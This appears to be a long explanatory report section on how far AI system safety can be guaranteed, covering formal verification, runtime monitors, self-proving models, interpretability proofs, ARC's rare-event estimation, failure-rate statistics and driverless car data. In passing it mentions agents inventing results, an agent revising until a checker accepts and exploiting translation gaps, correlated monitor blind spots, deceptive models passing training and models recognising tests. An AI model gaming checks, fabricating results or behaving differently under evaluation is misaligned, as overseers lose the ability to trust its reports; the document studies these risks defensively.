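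An AI could still mislead people by weakening the specification, adding an assumption that makes the theorem trivial, or exploiting a bug in the checker. The checks on Claude's 2026 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem show how people can guard against this. Claude wrote the 13-million-line proof in 11 days. Anthropic reports that Lean accepted it and that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool then confirmed that the theorem statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library.

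The statement of a theorem about software takes more work to check than that of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is short enough to check by eye: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is a whole number greater than 2. Even "the program exits normally" depends on a description of what each processor instruction does and how Linux responds to requests. If that description wrongly stated that an instruction leaves memory unchanged, the proof checker could accept a valid proof that does not apply to the real processor.

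People therefore have to trust the specification, the model of the hardware and operating system, and the checker, but not the AI that wrote the proof. Leip points out that people can reuse the checker and the model for many programs, so the effort of examining them is shared across those programs. Each new program still needs its own specification, but this is usually far shorter than the proof.

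AI has also changed which part of the work takes the most effort. Jackson and Wing estimated in 1996 that a proof cost about ten times as much as the specification. Yao gave AI models 423 specifications and asked them to write Lean code for each, with a proof that the code met the specification. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95 per cent, with up to 50 model calls for each. In *The proof is in the spec*, a post from the company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the main difficulty is now writing the specification and choosing the right model and assumptions. Their company sells help with this work, but the hospital's difficulty in defining a disclosure supports their view.

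### Verified systems still have bugs

Keles is optimistic about formal verification but objects that people trust the words "formally verified" too much. Systems such as seL4 and the compiler CompCert had bugs even after experts had reviewed them extensively. Keles explains that a bug report is easier to check than a claim of correctness, because it gives an input on which the program fails and anyone can try it. A proof of correctness covers every input, so a mistake in the definitions, the model or the checker may invalidate its conclusion, and such mistakes are hard to notice.

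In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a common compression library, and finding a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run. A proof about the machine instructions of the whole program would have had to include the runtime, which is one reason Leip and Keles favour such proofs. Keles adds that they also remove the need to trust the compiler, but that the models of the processor and of Linux still have to be checked.

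Commercial products can have similar gaps. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in three cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified software. The two companies are in a public dispute, and Cryspen published a reply about the strengths and limits of formal verification. The proof may not cover the faulty code, so a vulnerability does not by itself show that the proof was wrong. But a customer who saw only the word "verified" would not know which parts had no proof.

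Keles expects this problem to grow. When a proof took years, experts could assume that the property it proved was not trivial, because the researchers' reputations depended on it. AI can now produce far more proofs than experts can review. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead list the properties they proved, the system they proved them about, and what they had to trust.

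That seems a better practice, and it would take little effort. The objection is weaker as an argument for relying on tests alone. Although a bug report is strong evidence of a bug, FFmpeg's faulty line ran five million times without producing one, so a lack of reports can be poor evidence of correctness. Fuzzing the verified zlib was still worthwhile, because it tested something the proof had assumed.

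### What the hospital gets from a proved gateway

Suppose an AI has proved that the hospital's compiled gateway never forwards a record number to an outside address, and a trusted checker has accepted the proof. If the hospital uses this gateway and all outgoing email must pass through it, the agent cannot email a file with a record number in its text to an outside address, even if a malicious email tricks it into trying.

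The gateway will not stop "HR 1234 5678", because of the spaces, or a scanned page that shows the number in a picture. The agent could also send four digits in one email and four in the next. Engineers can extend the specification to cover each of these cases by requiring the gateway to ignore spaces, refuse pictures and keep track of what it has already sent to each address. None of these changes would stop a paraphrase such as "The lump your sister had removed was malignant".

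Compartments can give a stronger guarantee. The hospital could run two agents on a kernel like seL4, one that can read records but not send email, and another that can send email but not read records. If the agents have no way to communicate, the second cannot paraphrase a diagnosis that only the records contain. Engineers can prove this without defining what counts as a disclosure, because the proof is about where data can go, not what the words mean. The second agent could still reveal an illness that a patient had mentioned in an email, unless the hospital also kept patients' emails separate from one another.

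This arrangement would work for sending out directions to the hospital, but the second agent could not tell patients their test results. For that, the hospital would have to open a channel between the agents. Engineers could prove that information from the records leaves only through this channel, but someone would still have to decide which messages to let through.

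## Can single actions or average behaviour be guaranteed?

Engineers can guarantee that every action an agent takes obeys a rule if a program can check the rule and the agent always has a safe alternative when the check fails. Guarantees about average behaviour are much less developed. Researchers have proved useful ones only for very small networks, and the best new method for estimating rare failures works on untrained networks.

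### A monitor and a backup

Runtime assurance places a simple, verified monitor between a complicated controller and the world. The monitor checks each action the controller proposes, and a backup takes over if the check fails. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s, and the gatekeeper in Guaranteed Safe AI works in the same way.

Suppose an AI is driving a delivery cart along a hospital corridor towards a closed door 3 metres away. The cart is moving at 2 metres per second and can slow by 1 metre per second each second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. The AI proposes to keep the same speed for another second, which would leave the cart 1 metre from the door and unable to stop in time. A monitor that checks only whether the next action causes a collision would approve this action, because the cart would not hit anything during that second.

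The monitor therefore has to check that the cart will still be able to stop. If the door is at distance d, the speed is v and the braking rate is b, the condition is

d ≥ v<sup>2</sup> / 2b.

This condition is an invariant, a statement that remains true at every step:

1. It is true when the cart sets off.
2. The monitor approves an action only if the condition will stay true throughout it.
3. If the monitor rejects the action, the cart brakes. Braking shortens the distance to the door and the distance needed to stop by the same amount, so the condition stays true.

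The cart therefore never hits the door, however badly the AI drives. The proof requires no information about the AI, but it does rely on the braking rate. If a wet floor halved that rate, the cart would need 4 metres to stop.

The third step is the reason for a safe fallback state. A cart can simply stop and stay stopped, but an aircraft needs a fallback manoeuvre because it can't stop in mid-air. Since 2014, F-16 fighters have carried a system that continually calculates whether the aircraft could still avoid the ground by rolling upright and climbing. If the pilot waits too long, the system performs the manoeuvre itself. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

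If a system has a limited number of states, a computer can work out which ones are recoverable. It starts with every state that obeys the rule and removes any state from which every available action might lead outside the set. It repeats this until no more states need to be removed. Each remaining state then has at least one action that is certain to keep the system inside the set. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues used this method to build "shields" for AI systems that learn by trial and error. A shield either offers the system only safe actions or replaces its unsafe choices. The computation required grows quickly, because just 50 yes-or-no facts about the world give about 10<sup>15</sup> states.

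The hospital's email agent has an easy fallback for its rule about records, because the monitor can always refuse to send the next message.

Other rules make refusal less safe. If an agent moves an appointment by cancelling the old one before booking a new one, and the monitor allows the cancellation but blocks the booking, the patient has no appointment. The monitor should therefore block the cancellation until the new appointment is booked. If someone writes in with chest pain, silence may be the worst response. The backup then has to be a member of staff, and no proof about the software can show that one is available.

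### Answers that come with a proof

Monitoring is easier when the model has to supply the evidence. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to answer a question and then prove to a verifier that the answer is correct. The models use interactive proofs, in which the verifier can send the prover questions, often chosen at random, before it accepts or rejects.

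For example, suppose a woman who can't tell red from green wants proof that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. She shows them to a friend, hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks the friend whether she did. A friend who can see a difference will always know, but if the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess and has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row.

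Soundness here means that the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, a small bound proved for that verifier. This holds for every question and every prover, including a hostile one with unlimited computing power. The model's ability to prove its right answers is measured only as an average over typical questions. If the verifier accepts its answers to a fraction β of these questions, at least a fraction β − s of its answers are correct.

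Amit and colleagues tested the idea on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof consists of the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides that sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6. Here s is zero, because no proof of a wrong answer exists.

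A small transformer trained only to give answers was right for 99.8 per cent of pairs of numbers up to 10,000. After training on examples of accepted proofs, a model could prove 60.3 per cent of its answers, and further training that rewarded it for producing proofs that the verifier accepted raised this to 78.3 per cent. The best method added intermediate steps of the calculation to the training examples, and the resulting model was right 98.6 per cent of the time and proved its answer 96.0 per cent of the time. The verifier would reject the other 4 per cent of its answers, more than half of which were correct but had faulty proofs.

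Many developers now train language models with rewards from automatic checkers, a practice that Amit and colleagues regard as an implementation of their reward method. But the guarantee comes from running the verifier on each answer the deployed model gives, so a model trained with a verifier and then used without one has no such guarantee.

So far each task has needed its own trained model, and each needs its own verifier. In theory, interactive proofs exist for a huge range of problems, but finding the proof may take an impractical amount of computation. Computer scientists therefore look for "doubly efficient" proofs, which keep the work manageable for both the prover and the verifier. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes using them for AI safety.

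The task also needs a precise definition of a right answer. The hospital's agent could prove in this way that it had offered a patient the earliest free appointment, but not that an email reveals nothing about an illness, because nobody has a verifier for that.

### When an AI translates the rule

Some researchers get a language model to write the missing check. The system that Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) present in *FORMALJUDGE* examines the log of what an agent did:

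1. A language model breaks the user's request into small factual questions, such as what the trip cost.
2. Ordinary software reads some of the answers directly from the log, and the language model supplies the rest.
3. The system writes the user's rules in Dafny.
4. An automatic solver determines whether the facts satisfy the rules.

In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel booking that starts on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 and a hotel for $300, which is within the budget. But the flight arrives on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on the 15th, so the solver rejects the trip.

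Zhou and colleagues describe this as a mathematical guarantee. The solver proves that the agent obeyed the rules, provided the language model translated them correctly and got the facts right. With the facts filled in, the proof in the Paris example only compares 750 with 800 and one date with another, which an ordinary program could do just as reliably. Their system beat a language model that wrote its own checks in Python, but I suspect most of the improvement came from splitting the task into small questions.

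They tested it on logs from seven agents in three sets of tasks, using Claude Opus 4.5 for the language work. Its verdicts matched the majority vote of a panel of three AI models, one of which was also Claude Opus 4.5, between 64 and 97 per cent of the time. This was 5 to 31 percentage points better than asking Claude Opus 4.5 for a verdict directly. It did best at catching agents that had invented results, where even a small language model acting as the judge scored over 90 per cent on much larger agents. Because the panel's vote was the standard, a mistake that the judge shared with the panel would count as a success.

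Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes split up the request wrongly or misread the log. For the rule "never reveal a patient's condition", such a system might use the model to check whether an email reveals a condition. If the model misses a disclosure, the solver will prove that the email is allowed.

The system's feedback also helped agents correct their work. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw which formal rules it had broken and tried again, its score for safe behaviour rose from 70.7 to 99.8 per cent in three rounds. But an agent that keeps revising until a checker accepts its work may also find the gaps in the translation.

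The hospital could get a stronger guarantee by having staff approve a fixed set of formal rules in advance and taking addresses and dates directly from the email software. No language model would then have to interpret anything when the agent sends a message.

### Proofs of average accuracy

Another approach is to prove, without examining every input, how often a network is right. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 small transformers. Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's weights how it computes its answers.

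Each network received four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so it was feasible to measure a network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues studied the weights. They found that the attention a number receives grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, and that the network then copies the number with the most attention.

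The proof could skip most inputs because attention takes a weighted average. If a network is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on mixtures of them, so it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). Grouping cases together and assuming the worst about each group shortened the proof further.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
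|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group cases and assume the worst | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the path that bypasses attention | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the resulting error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The last proof guarantees a lower accuracy than random guessing would achieve, although the networks are almost always right. Proofs of similar length can thus give very different bounds. The bounds tended to be better when the simplified description was closer to what the network does.

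A loss of five percentage points matters far more for safety than for accuracy. If an agent leaked a record in one task in a million, a proof with that much slack could guarantee only that it leaks one in at most about 5 per cent of tasks. The proof also needs a mathematical description of the inputs. Gross and colleagues could assume that every set of four numbers was equally likely, but nobody can describe the hospital's incoming email so simply.

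The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks is that small errors add up. Any part of the network that the explanation leaves out is treated as noise, and the proof must allow for the worst possible combination of noise from different parts. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the true one.

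Later work has extended the method without removing this obstacle. The networks that picked out the largest number had only attention, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof of how the ReLU units in another small network do arithmetic. Writing a new proof by hand for each model is laborious, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) addresses this by using a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with a single list of features. The paper shows how to turn that description into a proof.

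The proof bounds the error layer by layer. If a layer can magnify differences in its input by up to K, the error after it is at most K times the error before it, plus any new error from the description of that layer. With K = 10, an error in the first layer could be 1,000 times larger three layers later. For a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers but not for the whole model.

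Better descriptions would help. When Ladner and Althoff retrained their feature-finding network to track one layer of GPT-2 more closely, their proven upper limit on the mismatch fell by about 90 per cent. With standard feature-finding networks, however, the mismatch grew in later layers.

### Estimates instead of proofs

Worst-case assumptions are often far too pessimistic. One hundred errors of size 0.01 can add up to 1, but if their signs are unrelated, the total will typically be about 0.1. A proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless it shows that the errors partly cancel.

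A heuristic estimate instead assumes that things are unrelated until analysis finds a connection. Suppose an agent leaks a record only if two conditions both occur, and each occurs in one task in 100. With no known link between them, the estimate is one leak in 10,000 tasks. If someone then discovers that the same kind of email triggers both, the estimate has to rise. A proof based only on the two separate probabilities could not guarantee a leak rate below one in 100.

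*Competing with sampling*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that ARC hopes to train models to avoid catastrophes, which requires estimating how likely a model is to cause one. Running the model on random inputs is an extremely slow way to get this estimate if catastrophes are rare. ARC also needs a reliable way to recognise a catastrophe, which is a separate problem.

In a 2025 paper, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models produce particular rare words. One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the word more likely and then corrects for favouring them. If the search makes the word 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. The other fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and extends it to cases too rare to observe. Importance sampling did better, and both beat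 ordinary random sampling. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, the team then moved to simpler networks with random weights.

In the latest work, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. Their method resembles interval bound propagation, but it passes averages and other statistics rather than ranges from layer to layer.

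The two-unit network from earlier, y = relu(x) + relu(−x), shows how this works. Suppose x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each unit then has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. Adding the means gives the correct mean for y, about 0.80. The variance of y is about 0.36, because one unit is always 0 when the other is positive. A method that treats the units as unrelated would get about 0.68, but one that also tracks how pairs of units vary together gets the correct variance. Wu and colleagues can also track relations among three or four units, which is more accurate in wide networks but takes more computation.

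For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their best methods sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did especially well on rare events. One version could estimate probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30 per cent, using about as much arithmetic as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. Random sampling with that much arithmetic would almost always find no cases.

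These are estimates, so they do not guarantee anything about a particular network. The theorem behind them limits the average error over networks with random weights, and applies when the layers are wide enough for the network's depth. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The methods were also often slower despite doing less arithmetic, because the software was not optimised.

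Training is the bigger difficulty because it creates relations among many units that the current method would miss, and those relations make a trained network useful or dangerous. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be a way to update the estimate after each small change in training, probably with extra information about which relations to track. ARC thinks that if this worked for the most capable models, it could reveal a deceptive model that behaved well on every training input. The method would also have to handle realistic inputs, such as a hospital's email, for which people have examples but no formula.

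In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director argues that every regularity in a network's behaviour very probably has an explanation, but that finding it will more likely than not be much harder than training the network. The director gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, but considers the attempt worthwhile because success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

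## How much do clean tests show?

If n randomly chosen tests all pass, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. About 3,000 clean tests can support the claim that the hospital's agent leaks a record in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. But no practical number of tests can show that failures are rare enough when a system handles a billion tasks a day, or when one failure could be catastrophic.

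These figures assume that the tests are independent random draws from actual use, that testers recognise every failure, and that evaluation awareness does not change the results.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose the agent leaks a record with probability p on each task. It then passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is high, a long run of clean tests would be very unlikely. The 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which the run has a probability of only 5 per cent:

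(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean tests, the hospital can say that the agent leaks in fewer than about 3 of every 10,000 tasks. At 2,000 tasks a day, that still allows about four leaks a week.

The 95 per cent describes how often the method works. If many hospitals each ran 10,000 tests on agents that leaked at exactly this rate, about one hospital in 20 would see no leaks and wrongly conclude that its agent leaked less often. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n, so the hospital would need about 50 per cent more tests to establish the same bound.

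Bounding a system's failure rate at one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests. If people used the system a billion times a day, it could still fail 1,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 3 billion clean tests, which would cost $300 million at 10 cents each. The developer would have to repeat them for the next model.

### The chance that the next tests are clean

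A hospital may want to know how likely the agent is to get through the next week without a leak. Unlike the 3/n rule, Bayesian statistics can give this probability. It starts with a prior, which is how likely each failure rate seemed before the tests, and updates it with the results.

A uniform prior treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability density of p is (n + 1)(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, and the probability that the next m tasks are also clean is

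(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 10,000 clean tests, the next task has a 99.99 per cent chance of being clean. But the next 10,000 tasks, which the agent would complete in five days, have only about a 50 per cent chance of all being clean. The chance that all 730,000 tasks in a year would be clean is about 1.4 per cent.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives a similar result for running time. If an observer starts with a particular kind of ignorance about a program and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the observer should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing.

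They admit that this prior is rather unrealistic. The uniform prior is too, since it gives an even chance that the agent leaks in more than half of its tasks, and nobody would test an agent that bad. But a more optimistic prior has to be very strong to make much difference. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants to conclude, after 1,000 clean hours, that a program has an even chance of running for a million more without failing. In one of their examples, the observer must have put that chance at 46 per cent before the test, so the 1,000 hours raise it by only four percentage points. Most of the confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a proof about part of the system.

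### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Regulators require that some aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. That is the risk from a single system, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

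*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test software to a similar standard. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies day and night would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

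Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could avoid the wait by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required reliability, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

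Progress slows because testers tend to find the faults that cause failures most often first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, increasing total testing time twelvefold raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

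These calculations leave out that AI developers can test a model much faster than a single hospital would use it, by running thousands of copies at once. Three million tasks are about four years of work for the hospital's agent, but a developer with enough computers could run them in days. Butler and Finelli accept that fast testing can work for a system that rarely receives an input. In their example, a system that gets one input a day, but can be tested on one every tenth of a second, needs about 16 months of testing instead of more than a million years. But users of a popular AI model also run thousands of copies at once, so the developer's advantage depends on the number of tests compared with the number of uses. Someone also has to check the result of every test.

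Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around the software so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. British guidelines for nuclear power at the time barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. About 30,000 clean tests can support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further reliability the system needs. The hospital's mail gateway is one such mechanism for leaks that contain a record number.

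### What 270 million driverless miles show

Driverless cars are a good test of these arguments because fleets of them have now driven very long distances. In 2016, when Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used the US averages of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

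| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The figures in the first row follow from the 3/n rule. Those in the last row give the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not show that cars were safe, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they went on sale.

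In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one participant asks why a test fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is feasible, but testing with that many cars would expose the public to the risk the test was meant to measure.

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That works out to about 183 such crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers. This is strong evidence, and it took less driving to get because the difference is so large. Kalra and Paddock's 161 million miles was the distance needed to show an improvement of only 20 per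 cent.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the US average, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even with no deaths, the distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles in the table. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and reports 95 per cent fewer such crashes, which implies about three crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

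In three cities Waymo had no crashes with a serious injury or death, which it reports as a reduction of 100 per cent in each. The 3/n rule shows how much the strength of this evidence varies:

| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes per million miles, human drivers | Upper bound for Waymo (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
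| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The bound is less than a third of the human rate in Los Angeles, only slightly below it in Austin and above it in Atlanta. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15 per cent chance of driving the Atlanta distance without a serious crash.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million of Waymo's miles. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but the sample there was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two limitations of the study. The cars did not use freeways during that period, and they often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo's own comparison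 also excludes freeways.

Waymo therefore has good evidence that its cars injure fewer people on the kinds of road it has driven. But it collected this evidence by carrying passengers, after deciding on other grounds that the cars were safe enough. Deploying a system before collecting such evidence would be much harder to justify for an AI whose first serious failure could kill thousands of people.

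### Getting more information from each test

Testers can search for failures instead of drawing tests at random. They might write emails to trick the hospital's agent, or have a program adjust an email repeatedly until the agent leaks something. This often finds failures that random tests would miss, but it does not measure how common they are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a search may find a failure too rare to ever occur in use, or miss a common one by trying the wrong inputs.

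Importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton used to estimate the probability of rare words, lets testers focus on the cases they suspect are riskiest and still estimate the overall failure rate. Suppose 1 per cent of the hospital's tasks involve a request from a lawyer, and staff suspect that these are the riskiest. Of 10,000 random tests, only about 100 would involve lawyers. Testers could instead run 5,000 tests with lawyers and 5,000 without. If the agent leaked in five of the lawyer tests, they would estimate a leak rate of one in 1,000 for lawyers' requests. Since those requests make up 1 per cent of tasks, they would add about one leak per 100,000 tasks to the overall rate.

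But the other 99 per cent of the work then gets fewer tests. If all 5,000 of those tests were clean, the bound for ordinary tasks would be about 6 in 10,000, twice as high as after 10,000 clean random tests. Importance sampling gives much better estimates of the failures people expect, but it can weaken the evidence about those nobody thought of.

Jones and colleagues get more information from each test by measuring how close it came to failure. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request it refuses once may succeed on another attempt. They call the probability that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Two clean tests look the same in a log, even if one request would succeed once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion.

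Their method estimates how high this probability would be for the worst request in a much larger set:

1. Take a sample of requests, say 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability p of each. Testers can run each request many times or, for a specific answer, calculate the probability directly from the model.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier requests.
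3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of requests at or above it.
4. Extend the line to the share that corresponds to one request in 100,000, for example.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The line implies that −log p for the worst request shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose −log p is 8 for the worst request in 100 and 4 for the worst in 1,000, which means success rates of about 0.03 and 1.8 per cent. The forecast is then 2 for 10,000 requests, or about 14 per cent, and 1 for 100,000, or about 37 per cent. A developer could therefore see no failures in 1,000 single attempts and still have good reason to worry.

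Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They measured up to 1,000 requests and forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they went from 900 requests to 90,000. Some were so far off that the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ten.

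The forecast is useful as an early warning but not as a guarantee. The experiments tested forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many requests as in the sample, so a forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion, a millionfold increase, would extend the line far beyond the tested range. If a rare kind of request behaves differently and the sample contains none, the line cannot reflect it. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the sample, but attackers change their requests when the first ones fail.

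### When tests are not independent

The 3/n rule works only if each test adds new evidence, but AI test sets often contain many versions of the same case. Suppose the hospital's 10,000 tests come from 100 basic emails, each with 100 variants that change the names and dates. If the agent handles all the variants of an email in the same way, the 10,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 100. The bound is then about 3 in 100, a hundred times higher than the 3 in 10,000 calculated from the full count.

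Usually the variants are only partly alike. Survey statisticians use a rough formula for the effective number of tests:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is the number of variants per email, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ = 0.05, the hospital's 10,000 tests give about as much information as 1,700 unrelated tests. With ρ = 0.5, they give about as much as 200. If every test is clean, testers can't estimate ρ from the results alone, so they have to judge it from how they wrote the tests. Adding basic emails usually helps much more than adding variants.

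Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose three AI monitors check each outgoing email, and each misses one leak in 100. If their mistakes were independent, only one leak in a million would get past all three. But if one leak in 200 is worded so subtly that no monitor detects it, at least one in 200 gets past them all.

Conventional software has the same problem. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program, then ran them on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. The hospital therefore cannot multiply the monitors' miss rates to find how often all three miss the same leak. To show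 by testing that this happens for fewer than one leak in a million, it would need about 3 million independent examples of leaks, with at least one monitor catching each.

### What a single failure proves

One genuine leak disproves the claim that the agent never leaks, even if the testers found it by guesswork or an attacker wrote the email. A thousand clean tests support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

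A single failure gives much less information about how often the agent leaks. If exactly one of 1,000 random tests fails, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. If testers found the leak by deliberately searching for one, they cannot calculate a rate from it.

But engineers can investigate a failure and may be able to fix its cause. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, so earlier clean tests may not apply to the repaired system. Repeating the old tests helps catch new mistakes, but those tests are no longer a random sample if the engineers adjusted the agent until it passed them. To apply the 3/n rule to the repaired agent, the hospital has to draw new tests and start counting from zero.

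## When do test results fail to predict behaviour in use?

Test results fail to predict behaviour in use when the tasks in use differ from those tested, when the system changes after testing, or when the model behaves differently because it detects a test. The 3/n rule assumes that none of this happens, and if any of it does, running more tests of the same kind does not help. Engineers have long dealt with the first two problems. Test detection is a newer one, and by late 2026 evaluators could not tell whether some leading models had become safer or only better at recognising tests.

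### When the work changes

Test results can fail to predict behaviour when the cases in use differ from the cases in the tests, which statisticians call distribution shift. Suppose the hospital's agent passes 10,000 tests drawn at random from last summer's email. In the autumn the hospital opens a vaccination clinic, and 1 per cent of the agent's tasks now come from schools asking which pupils have been vaccinated. None of the tests involved a school, so they don't rule out the agent leaking a record in every one of these tasks. The bound on its failure rate therefore rises from 0.03 per cent to about 1.03 per cent.

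Test results can also fail to predict behaviour when a model is used with different settings from those tested. When OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, it ran the safety evaluations at the lowest level of reasoning available in use, because that level covers the vast majority of usage. The results are weaker evidence of how the models behave for people who choose a higher level.

The hospital can keep its tests current by drawing them from recent email, but later emails may differ from the ones it tested. Attackers make this worse because they look for requests that the testers did not think of.

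### When the system changes

Clean test results are evidence about the version of the agent that was tested. The hospital's agent changes when the supplier updates the model or when staff edit its instructions or give it a new tool. An agent that has never leaked a record by email might, once it can use a calendar, put a diagnosis in the title of an invitation.

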